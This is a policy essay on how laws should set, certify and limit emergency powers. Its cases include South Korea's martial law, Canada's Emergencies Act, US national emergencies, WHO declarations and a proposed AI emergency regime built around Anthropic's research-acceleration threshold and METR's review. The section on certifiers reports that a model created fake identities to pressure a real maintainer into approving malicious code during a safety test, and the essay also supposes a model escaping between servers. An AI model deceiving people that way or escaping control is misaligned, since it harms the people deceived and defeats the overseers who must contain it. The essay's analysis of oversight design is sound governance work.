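Even a clear numerical threshold is hard to apply when the quantity can't be measured precisely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how close the decision was in one case. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. The plausible range for METR's later estimate ran from about 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

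The word "expect" let Anthropic declare the threshold met on November 10 without waiting for a clearer measurement. In its securities filing, the company based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, it had said in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the research is going, not about a single model.

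There was good reason to act early because, as Zinner explains, the research that causes faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark shows it. Anthropic had told investors on November 2 that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A trigger that required observed harm, or even observed acceleration, would probably have caused the same delay.

Outsiders, however, have almost no way to check an expectation. Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw more, but Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic was declaring a threshold against its own apparent interest, which makes the declaration easier to believe. A government that wanted emergency powers would have the opposite interest,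 and the same wording would let it claim them based on a private forecast.

Crossing the threshold also commits Anthropic to fairly little. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap, which include keeping central records of all critical AI development and searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The policy does not require the company to stop training models. By the earlier arithmetic, such a limited response is a reason to accept weak evidence. If a needless response does 0.1 units of harm and a missed danger does 100, acting is justified when the probability of danger is about 0.1 percent. If the response were a shutdown that did 20 units of harm, the probability would have to be about 17 percent.

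A legislature could write two triggers into one law. A forecast of danger might be enough to let officials inspect a developer's records, while an order to shut down a model would require an observed event or much stronger test results. The law could require anyone who relies on a forecast to write down what they expect to happen and by what date, so that others can later compare the forecast with events.

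## Choosing who declares that the condition has been met

Under the flood law, the mayor must wait for the hydrologist's forecast. In Texas, however, one official both judges the danger and orders the evacuation, so a resident who doubts the danger has to trust the person who gains power by declaring it.

### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic usually had two consuls, elected for a year, who could block each other. In a crisis the Senate could advise a consul to name a dictator, who would command alone for at most six months. The Senate did not hold the office itself, and the consul normally named somebody else and then took orders from him.

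This arrangement suggests that whoever declares an emergency should not gain power from it, because a consul who was about to lose authority had no reason to exaggerate the danger.

A consul had a reason to resist naming a dictator. In 249 BC the Senate told Publius Claudius Pulcher, a consul who had just lost a fleet, to name one. He chose a former clerk, and the Romans forced the man out of office. A drafter who separates the certifier from the person who receives the power should therefore plan for a certifier who refuses to act, for instance by naming a deputy. The Roman custom also offered no protection against a general with an army in the city. In 82 BC Sulla captured Rome, let it be known that the city needed a dictator, and offered himself.

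### Five possible certifiers

A modern law can leave it to the legislature, a court, an expert body or the executive that will use the power to decide whether the condition has been met, or it can rely on an automatic indicator.

| Certifier | Speed | Access to evidence | Independence from whoever gets the power | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Minutes to hours | Good, through police and intelligence agencies | None | Elections and later inquiries |
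| Legislature | Hours to weeks | Mostly what the executive shares | Weak if one party controls both | Elections |
| Court | Hours for a narrow question, often months | What the parties present | Usually strong | Published reasons and appeals |
| Expert body | Hours to weeks | Good within its field | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Weak unless it must publish its reasons |
| Automatic indicator | Immediate once the figures appear | Only the chosen figures | Strong if nobody can manipulate the figures | Rests with those who chose the indicator |

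The executive's main advantage as certifier is that it already has the evidence. If a law gives the decision to someone else, it must also require that person to be given the evidence, or the certifier will depend on a summary written by the officials who want the power. Judges can approve a search warrant at night because the question is narrow and the police have to present their grounds. A judge who had to decide overnight whether a country faced a national emergency would be in a much weaker position.

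An expert's independence depends on the terms of her job. If a mayor could dismiss the hydrologist whose forecast would give the mayor new powers, residents would have little reason to trust that forecast. A fixed term and a duty to publish the forecast would help. Even an automatic indicator depends on the people who collect the figures. The World Bank's pandemic insurance counted reported cases and deaths, so a government that wanted to hide an outbreak could have kept the count down by testing fewer people.

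Many democracies let the executive declare an emergency and ask other institutions to review the declaration afterwards. South Korea, Canada and the United States have recently tested this arrangement.

### South Korea: a declaration reversed in six hours

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, after the cabinet discusses it. If a majority of all National Assembly members vote to demand an end to martial law, the president must lift it.

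President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, accusing the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralysing the government. ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention* reports that soldiers then broke windows to enter the Assembly building but did not reach the main chamber. The speaker opened a session there at 12:47 a.m., and at around 1 a.m. lawmakers, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. It formally ended at 4:30 a.m. after a cabinet meeting.

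The Assembly came close to losing its chance to vote. The Constitutional Court described the night in its April 4, 2025 ruling removing Yoon from office (in English in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). Police had blocked the entrances, so some members climbed over walls and others never got in. Yoon had ordered commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members arrived. The court credited the Assembly's success to public resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If martial law had instead ended automatically unless the Assembly approved it within hours, blocking the building would not have helped Yoon.

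All eight justices voted to remove him. They held that martial law requires an actual crisis and examined his claim that there was one. He had complained of 22 impeachment motions against officials, but only two impeachment cases were under way. The budget cuts he objected to had passed only a committee. Suspicions of election fraud did not amount to a crisis either. He had briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine cabinet members without letting them give their views, so the cabinet had not really discussed the declaration.

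In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong, a South Korean judge, notes that the court rejected Yoon's claim that martial law was a political question beyond its review. The court held that a president's subjective sense of crisis was not enough to justify martial law. The ruling came 111 days after the case was filed, which was fast for a constitutional trial but too late to stop martial law on the night Yoon declared it.

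Criminal courts then dealt with how the declaration was made. As Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence in July 2026 for offences that included violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation to hide that lapse, and using presidential guards to resist arrest. In February, a lower court had sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. He appealed, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

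A judgment issued on December 4, 2026 is especially relevant to choosing a certifier. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the Seoul High Court sentenced Yoon to 23 years over drone flights into North Korea. The flights were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) dates them to around October 2024, about two months before he declared martial law.

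An official who commands an army may be able to cause the harm that would trigger conditional powers. An independent certifier would not fully solve this problem. If an official provoked North Korea into attacking, for example, the certifier could still correctly find that an attack had occurred. A law could require the certifier to examine what caused the event, and it could bar officials who deliberately caused it from using the powers.

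### Canada: an inquiry and the courts disagree

Under Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, the cabinet can declare a public order emergency only if it believes on reasonable grounds that there is a threat to the security of Canada, as the law governing the country's intelligence service defines that term. The situation must also be a national emergency that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

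The Canadian government first used the Emergencies Act on February 14, 2022. Protesters against COVID-19 rules had filled central Ottawa with trucks for more than two weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. The emergency measures let police clear the protests and let banks freeze accounts without a court order. The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 votes to 151 on February 21, and the government revoked it two days later, before the Senate voted.

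The intelligence service had concluded that the protests did not meet the definition in the law that governs it. Its director nevertheless advised the prime minister to use the Act, and the cabinet decided that it could draw on more information than the service had considered. The legislature had borrowed the service's definition without saying how much weight to give the service's view of whether it was met.

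The Act requires a public inquiry after every emergency. In February 2023 the commissioner, Judge Paul Rouleau, reluctantly concluded that the cabinet had met the threshold, and he accepted that reasonable, informed people could disagree. The government had kept its legal advice secret, so he could not see the full basis for the cabinet's belief that it had read the law correctly.

The Federal Court came to the opposite conclusion in January 2024. Justice Richard Mosley held that the decision was unreasonable and went beyond the powers in the Act. Police had already cleared the blockade of the Ambassador Bridge, Canada's busiest crossing to the United States, under ordinary law. The evidence did not show the threat of serious violence that the definition required. Mosley admitted that he might have agreed with the ministers if he had been deciding with them at the time, without hindsight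 or a fuller record. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling.

The inquiry and the courts looked at largely the same events, so their disagreement is partly about how much discretion to give a cabinet acting under pressure. The inquiry started automatically and questioned the prime minister in public, while the courts could declare the decision unlawful. But the emergency lasted nine days, and the appeal ruling that the government had acted unlawfully came almost four years later, too late to help people who had needed their frozen accounts to pay that month's rent.

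### The United States: facts and the meaning of words

American courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on whether an emergency exists. In 1827 the Supreme Court held in *Martin v. Mott* that the president alone could judge whether there was enough danger of invasion to call out the militia. Two disputes that began in 2025 tested how far that deference extends.

Members of the National Guard normally serve under state governors, but a federal law lets the president take command of them in an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". President Trump used this law in Los Angeles in June 2025 after protests against immigration raids. The federal appeals court for the western states held that judges could review his decision but had to be highly deferential, and it let the deployment continue. In October a trial judge in Oregon blocked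 a similar deployment to Portland, finding that the president's account of the protests there was "simply untethered to the facts". Appeals judges disagreed about whether the deference owed to the president extended that far.

In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to let the Chicago deployment go ahead while the case continued. The Court thought that "regular forces" probably meant the military, so the president first had to show that he had legal authority to use soldiers to enforce the law in Illinois, and the government had not identified any. The Court could therefore rule against the president without deciding how violent the protests were. At the end of the month Trump announced that the Guard would leave Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

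The second dispute involved the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The Act allows the president to detain and deport a foreign country's citizens during a declared war with that country or an "invasion or predatory incursion" by that country or its government. In March 2025 Trump declared that the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua was carrying out such an attack on behalf of Venezuela's government. The same weekend, his administration used the Act to fly more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador.

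In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that people facing removal under the Alien Enemies Act must get notice and a chance to go to court, but it did not decide whether there was an invasion. In May it found that about 24 hours' notice, with no explanation of how to object, was too little. Lower courts disagreed about whether the Act's condition had been met. A federal judge in Texas accepted the president's factual claims but held that they did not describe an invasion or incursion as people in 1798 would have understood those words. A judge in Pennsylvania accepted the declaration. In September a panel of the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled 2–1 against the government, but the full court set that ruling aside to rehear the case and heard argument in January 2026.

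In the tariff case, too, the justices did not decide whether the emergencies were real. American judges have been more willing to say what a trigger means than to reject a president's account of the facts. A court is therefore a better check when the trigger is precise. A judge can ask for the forecast and compare it with the six metres set in the flood law, but if the law said only "a serious risk of flooding", a judge who deferred to the mayor would have almost nothing left to decide.

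The notice rulings suggest that judges who would hesitate to overrule a president about an invasion could still decide whether a particular man was a Venezuelan gang member before the government deported him. A law can let an official make the general declaration but require a court to approve each irreversible measure.

### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization declares international health emergencies, but governments hold most of the powers used in them. Under the International Health Regulations, the organization's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" only if an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through the spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. The director-general first consults a committee of outside experts and considers information from the affected country, but makes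 the final decision alone. A declaration leads to recommendations that governments may ignore, so it gives the director-general little additional power.

The committee on the new coronavirus met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split almost evenly over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited a week, then reconvened the committee and declared the emergency on January 30, when 18 countries outside China had reported cases. An independent panel led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf reviewed the response and concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. Some critics accused the WHO of deferring to China, which opposed a declaration and controlled access to Wuhan.

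The panel, which called February 2020 a lost month, found that most governments did little after the declaration. This makes the delay of about eight days less important. Tedros could certify the danger but could not make anyone respond. South Korea had the opposite weakness, because the person who certified the condition also commanded the soldiers.

The WHO also depends on the country with the outbreak for most of its evidence, and that country may lose trade and tourism if the evidence leads to a declaration. Governments must report serious outbreaks, but the WHO cannot send investigators without their permission. An expert committee does not solve this problem, because its members see the same incomplete reports.

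Letting an official overrule expert advisers can make it clearer who is responsible for a decision, though. In July 2022, nine members of the WHO's emergency committee on mpox opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway. He had to explain his decision publicly, so people knew whom to criticize. A committee that voted in private and gave no reasons would be harder to hold responsible.

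### When developers hold the evidence

The certifier of an AI emergency would face a similar difficulty, because AI developers hold the logs, internal test results and unreleased models that would show whether a dangerous threshold has been crossed. If the only gauge on a river belonged to a factory that an evacuation would close, even an honest and skilled hydrologist would have to ask the factory for the river's height.

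A developer may also tell the public something different from what it tells a trusted outsider. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both versions gave a best estimate below two, but only the private one showed how close the decision was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low.

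METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best available example of what an outside certifier can see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal records on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. Brinsa reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

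Anthropic set the limits of METR's assessment. It could decline individual requests, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. It could also remove any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The published assessment included its main conclusions but left out most of the evidence behind them, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

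Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the redactions might even serve safety, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could worsen the problem METR was measuring. But the company that an emergency order would burden should not decide alone what the certifier can show a court. A judge or a cleared legislative committee could read the full assessment in private and confirm that the published conclusion follows from it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

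METR also disclosed two pressures on itself. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR could also lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Neither fact shows that the conclusions were biased, and METR has criticized Anthropic before. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to investigate is less independent than a hydrologist who can take her own measurements.

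### Who could certify an AI emergency

A government testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could have legal power to demand records and the security clearance to handle them. Its staff could test a suspect model within hours if they had already worked with earlier versions. Ministers answer to the legislature for the institute's work. But if the same ministers will use the emergency powers, they should not be able to overrule or dismiss the staff who certify that the condition has been met. One US proposal makes the Homeland Security Secretary the certifier, which puts the decision even closer to the people who would act on it.

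An institute can also become part of the event it has to judge. Bot Mutiny reports that, during a test conducted by the UK institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. It may well be right, but a law would need someone else to certify an emergency that began in the institute's own test.

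An outside evaluator such as METR is more independent of the government. METR is funded by donations and has a published conflict-of-interest policy, so a minister who wanted a shutdown would have little influence over it. But a private organization would be a strange choice to hold public power, since voters cannot remove its leaders and it has no duty to stay in existence. A statute could reduce these problems by guaranteeing the evaluator access to records, requiring it to give written reasons and letting courts review its decisions. It could also forbid developers to end an evaluation because they disliked its findings. An evaluator with a team of METR's size could follow slow changes in research speed, but it would need many more people to investigate an escaped model overnight.

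A panel could combine staff from the institute, outside evaluators and a retired judge, with the legislature's main parties each choosing some members. Developers' engineers could answer questions but not vote. No single minister or company would control the result. The panel would be slower than one official, and its members might avoid personal responsibility for the decision, so the law should set a deadline and make them publish their individual votes.

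Requiring two certifiers to agree can also sharply reduce false alarms. The alarm described earlier catches 90 percent of dangers and sounds falsely in 5 percent of safe months. If a second certifier performs equally well and their errors are independent, both will recognize 81 percent of real dangers, and both will give a false alarm in only 0.25 percent of safe months. If danger arises in 10 months out of 1,000 and each missed danger causes a loss of 100, the value of the second certifier depends on the loss from each needless order.

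| Rule over 1,000 months | Needless actions | Missed dangers | Total cost if a needless action costs 2 | Total cost if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either certifier is enough | 96.5 | 0.1 | 203 | 1,941 |
| One certifier alone | 49.5 | 1 | 199 | 1,090 |
| Both must agree | 2.5 | 1.9 | 195 | 240 |

For a minor action such as an inspection, the three rules lead to almost the same loss, so a legislature may as well use the fastest one. For a shutdown with a loss of 20, acting on one certifier's word is worse than never acting, which leads to a loss of 1,000, while requiring both certifiers to agree is much better. The calculation ignores the time the second certifier takes. If a model were spreading between servers, waiting a day for a second opinion could do more harm than a few false alarms.

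Whether the institute and the evaluator make independent errors matters just as much. If both relied on test scores that the developer had chosen, one misleading score could lead both to the same mistake, and a second signature would add little. They should gather different evidence. For example, the institute could run its own tests on the model while the evaluator read the company's logs and interviewed its staff.

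If the law has separate triggers for inspections and shutdowns, the institute could order an inspection on its own authority, and the panel could then use the findings to decide whether the condition for a shutdown had been met. A developer might still delete its records or refuse to hand them over. The law could make either an offence and let the panel draw an unfavourable conclusion from it, provided the developer could first ask a judge to have the panel read any trade secrets in private.

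## Limiting the powers and making them end

An official can be right that an emergency exists and still keep emergency powers too long. In April 1961, generals in French Algeria tried to seize power, and President de Gaulle took emergency powers under Article 16 of the French constitution. The revolt collapsed within days. De Gaulle was able to keep the powers until the end of September because Article 16 let him decide how long the emergency lasted.

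### What officials may do while the emergency lasts

The flood law permits only two actions, ordering an evacuation and closing roads. A closed list like this restrains an official only if it is short and its actions fit the danger. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US president must name the statutes he intends to use, but *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 provisions that he can use once he has declared an emergency of any kind. A drafter can avoid this by attaching each action to a particular trigger. If the flood law also covered chemical spills, it could let the mayor order people to stay indoors during a spill but not during a flood.

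An action on the list can still be excessive. Under a proportionality rule, officials may use a measure only if it would help, no gentler measure would work as well, and the harm it does is in proportion to the danger. If the forecast showed water reaching only the three streets nearest the river, the mayor could not evacuate the whole zone. Judges hesitate to second-guess such decisions during a crisis, so a law can rank the measures in advance. It might require the technology secretary to cut a model's outside connections before ordering its deletion, or to explain in writing why cutting them would not work.

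Some rights stay protected even when violating them would be useful. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend many rights in a public emergency, but never the bans on torture and slavery. Germany's constitution allows detention without a judge's order for up to four days in a wartime emergency, but forbids the government to interfere with the Constitutional Court, which would have to enforce the other limits.

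Reports, compensation and a duty to restore address the effects of using the powers. The National Emergencies Act requires the president to report what each emergency costs, but not whether the measures worked. Compensation shares the burden more fairly and makes officials consider losses they might otherwise ignore. However, a mayor who had to pay it from the town's own budget might order an evacuation too late, so the state could pay most of the bill. A duty to restore is necessary because a power's effects can outlast it. For example, a health department that collected people's phone locations during an epidemic could keep the records after the law lapsed unless the law also required it to delete them.

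### Ackerman's rising majorities

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, and US law sets a 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorized. The length of the limit matters less than who can renew the power and how much support they need. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its founding in 1948, and its parliament can extend it a year at a time by simple majority.

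The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in 2004, with the attacks of September 11 in mind. He expected terrorists to strike again from time to time, but not to overthrow the government. He thought the greater long-term danger was that frightened politicians would permanently destroy civil liberties.

Under Ackerman's plan, a president could act alone for a week if the legislature was in session and for two weeks at most if it was not. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature approved it for two or three months. Each renewal would last two months. The first would need 60 percent of the vote, the second 70 percent, and all later ones 80 percent. The table applies this to a 100-seat chamber in which everyone votes, the first approval lasts two months, and the governing party has 56 seats.

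| Time of the vote | Votes needed to continue | Votes enough to end it | Opposition votes the governing party needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 months later | 60 | 41 | 4 |
| 4 months later | 70 | 31 | 14 |
| 6 months later, and every 2 months after that | 80 | 21 | 24 |

The governing party can start the emergency by itself, but six months later it needs the votes of more than half of the 44 opposition members to continue it. Ackerman thought this would restrain a president from the start, since harsh treatment of detainees in the first month could lose him votes in the fifth. It would also help legislators who were afraid of looking weak. They could vote for the emergency just after an attack, and later say that they had supported the president twice and that it was time to stop. After an emergency ended, the threshold for a new one would fall at the same pace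 as it had risen, so a president could not reset it by letting the powers lapse for a day.

Legislators can't judge whether to renew the powers if the executive controls what they know. Ackerman therefore wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. He also wanted full financial compensation for innocent people whom the police detained.

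Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, called the proposal brave but objected to creating gaps in the constitution's ordinary protections. Their objection is serious for detention without the usual evidence, the power Ackerman most wanted to regulate. It matters less for the flood law, which gives the mayor a specific power and leaves residents free to challenge her in court under the usual rules.

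The law professor David Cole doubted that legislators would protect unpopular minorities and trusted courts more. If most of the detainees were foreigners who could not vote, 80 members out of 100 might renew the emergency without losing support at home. Ackerman had conceded that this check might be weak in the United States at the time because its Arab and Muslim minorities were small. He had also considered the worry that officials would use elaborate emergency procedures more often simply because they existed.

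The rising threshold can also end emergency powers too soon. Once an extension requires 80 votes out of 100, 25 members could block it even if the other 75 thought the danger was still real, or they could demand something unrelated in return for their votes. An ordinary statute could not guarantee the 80-vote threshold, because 51 members could repeal it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60 percent for every extension after the first.

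In his reply, *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman granted that his critics had pointed to real problems. But he expected presidents to respond to the next attack by talking of war, and thought it would be far better for them to ask Congress for a limited state of emergency.

### How Congress lost its cheap way out

The United States has used weaker time limits for half a century. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force. One was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, according to the writer Becky Little. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act. Under the U.S. Code, an emergency now ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before. The Act also requires both houses to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

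The strongest check in the original Act was the concurrent resolution, which both houses could pass by simple majority to end an emergency without the president's signature. Congress lost this check because of an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the Justice Department decided to let him remain. The House of Representatives cancelled that decision by its own vote, as immigration law allowed. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so under the same reasoning it could no longer be used to end an emergency.

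In 1985 Congress changed "concurrent resolution" to "joint resolution" in the Act, so the president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency. If every member votes, overriding the veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from the 218 and 51 that would have been enough before the change. So 34 senators can now keep an emergency going for as long as the president wants it, whereas under Ackerman's plan 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end an old one.

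President Trump's 2019 border emergency shows how much the change matters. He declared it to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him most of the money. Weitzman (2021) cites a poll from that week in which 37 percent of Americans approved of the declaration and 55 percent disapproved. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those votes would have ended it under the 1976 text, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it four years later.

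Congress has also weakened its remaining checks. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency, and the full house then has three days to vote. *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (Roll Call, 2025) describes how the House decided in March 2025 that, for Trump's tariff emergencies, no remaining day of the session would count as a calendar day, so the deadlines could not run out. This was lawful because the Act lets each house change its own procedure.

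Republican leaders kept such votes off the floor until February 2026, when three of their members helped defeat another extension of the ban. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* put the chance of overriding a veto at "between zero and nil". An override would have needed 287 votes with 430 members voting.

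Congress rarely holds the six-month reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a Senate committee met twice in 1979 and 1980 to review an emergency over Iran, and no public record shows another such meeting until a member introduced a resolution in 2005 or 2006. By February 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. Biden signed it despite initially opposing it, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

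### Whether expiry dates make anyone reconsider

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Presidents had made or renewed at least 47 of them within the previous year, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. The oldest is the emergency over Iran, which President Carter declared on November 14, 1979, and Trump renewed again on November 3, 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies another year in one sentence, saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that work on agreements from 1981 continues.

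Presidents seem to renew some emergencies almost as a clerical matter. In 2018 the renewal notice for a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, came two months late, and the Brennan Center says the emergency "technically lapsed" in between. A president can also replace an emergency instead of renewing it. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, but President Obama had already declared a new one that protected the same property. For a time limit to hold, the law must therefore also restrict new declarations about the same circumstances, as Texas does for county judges.

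The annual deadline ends emergencies that no president wants to renew. Obama's 2009 declaration on swine flu seems to have ended this way, since nobody renewed or formally terminated it. A renewal doesn't always show that the system has failed, because most of the old emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and armed groups, and many legislators may be glad to have them continue. But a policy that has lasted 47 years no longer needs emergency procedures, and Congress could put it into an ordinary statute.

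Deadlines have worked better when legislators had to vote. After September 11, Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two allowed the government to demand business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that officials were using this provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then restored it with a ban on bulk collection. The deadline made Congress decide, but Snowden's public disclosure gave legislators a reason to change the provision.

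In 2007, Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing two anti-terrorism powers. One was preventive arrest, which the police had never used. Parliament brought both powers back in 2013.

Broader evidence comes from laws that scheduled US state agencies to close unless the legislature renewed them. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that 36 states had adopted such laws and about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took more time and staff than many legislatures wanted to give them. The comparison is loose, because an agency with employees and clients is harder to end than an unused emergency power. But a legislature with 47 emergencies to review every year would probably face the same demands on its time and staff.

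Recent reform bills would require the president to win a vote in Congress to keep an emergency in force. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would end a declaration after 20 days of legislative session unless Congress approved it, and a June 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026) would allow 30 calendar days. A majority in either house could end an emergency by withholding approval, and leaders could no longer help the president by blocking a vote, because the declaration would lapse without one. Diamond expects Trump to veto any such reform. The veto, which already makes it hard for Congress to end old emergencies, would then also make it hard to change the Act that allows them.

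### When expiry comes too late

Ackerman designed his schedule for emergencies that last months. South Korea's martial law lasted six hours, and Canada's emergency lasted nine days. In a crisis that short, the president might have finished acting before the first vote, and the later votes would never take place. The deadlines have to be in hours, like the 72-hour deadline in the flood law, and somebody must be able to meet that quickly. Germany's constitution lets a small joint committee of both chambers act when the full parliament cannot assemble in a wartime emergency. A legislature could appoint a similar committee in advance for other dangers, with opposition members on it.

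Even an hourly deadline offers no protection against an action that nobody can undo, such as breaching the levee and flooding the farms. A judge or a second certifier has to approve such an action first, and the law has to settle compensation in advance because money is the only remedy the farmers can get.

Some actions become irreversible gradually. If the technology secretary shut down a model that thousands of businesses used, most of them could manage for a day. After a month, some would have lost their customers, and lifting the order would not bring those businesses back. A 30-day limit borrowed from other emergency laws would be far too long. The secretary could be allowed to suspend a model for 24 hours on her own, and for longer only with the panel's approval.

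Deletion needs a stricter rule. The law could require the operator to give a court one copy under seal before destroying the rest, so that the developer could recover the model if the secretary turned out to be wrong. Someone could steal the sealed copy, however, and a judge might have to decide within hours whether to take that risk.

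## How war authorizations were stretched

On September 14, 2001, three days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the US Congress authorized President George W. Bush to use force against whoever was responsible. Congress let the president decide whom to fight, where and for how long. Later presidents stretched the authorization, meaning they used it for cases not plainly covered by its text or intended by Congress. They used it against groups that had taken no part in the attacks, including some that did not exist in 2001.

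The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a 60-day limit on fighting that Congress has not authorized. Presidents have avoided that limit mainly by interpreting the word "hostilities" narrowly. They did so in Libya in 2011 and in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

### What Congress agreed to in 2001

The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 107-40* (2001) allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons he "determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the September 11 attacks, or that harboured the attackers. Its stated aim is to prevent them from committing future terrorism. The law names no country or group and has no end date. The president both determines whether a group fits the description and commands the forces that attack it.

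According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*, the White House's first draft would also have let the president use force to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression against the United States, whoever was behind it. Congress refused and kept the authorization tied to September 11. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the Senate voted, the White House asked to add words that would have extended the power to the use of force inside the United States, and that he refused.

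Members of Congress saw wording that would have authorized a war on terrorism in general, and they took it out. This is unusually clear evidence that Congress did not agree to authorize such a war.

The Senate approved the final text 98 to 0, and the House approved it 420 to 1. Congressional Digest's *Legislative Background on War Authority* records that the one opponent was Barbara Lee, a California Democrat. In a newspaper article nine days later, she called the resolution a "blank check" to attack anyone involved in the September 11 attacks, in any country and without a time limit. She was right that it had no geographic or time limits. But even she described a power to attack people involved in September 11, and later critics have had to object to a wider power.

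### "Associated forces"

The 2001 law does not contain the phrase "associated forces". The Defense Department used it in a 2004 order about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and the Obama administration adopted it in court in 2009. In a 2012 speech, Jeh Johnson, then the department's chief lawyer, defined an associated force as an organized armed group that has entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and is also fighting the United States or its coalition partners.

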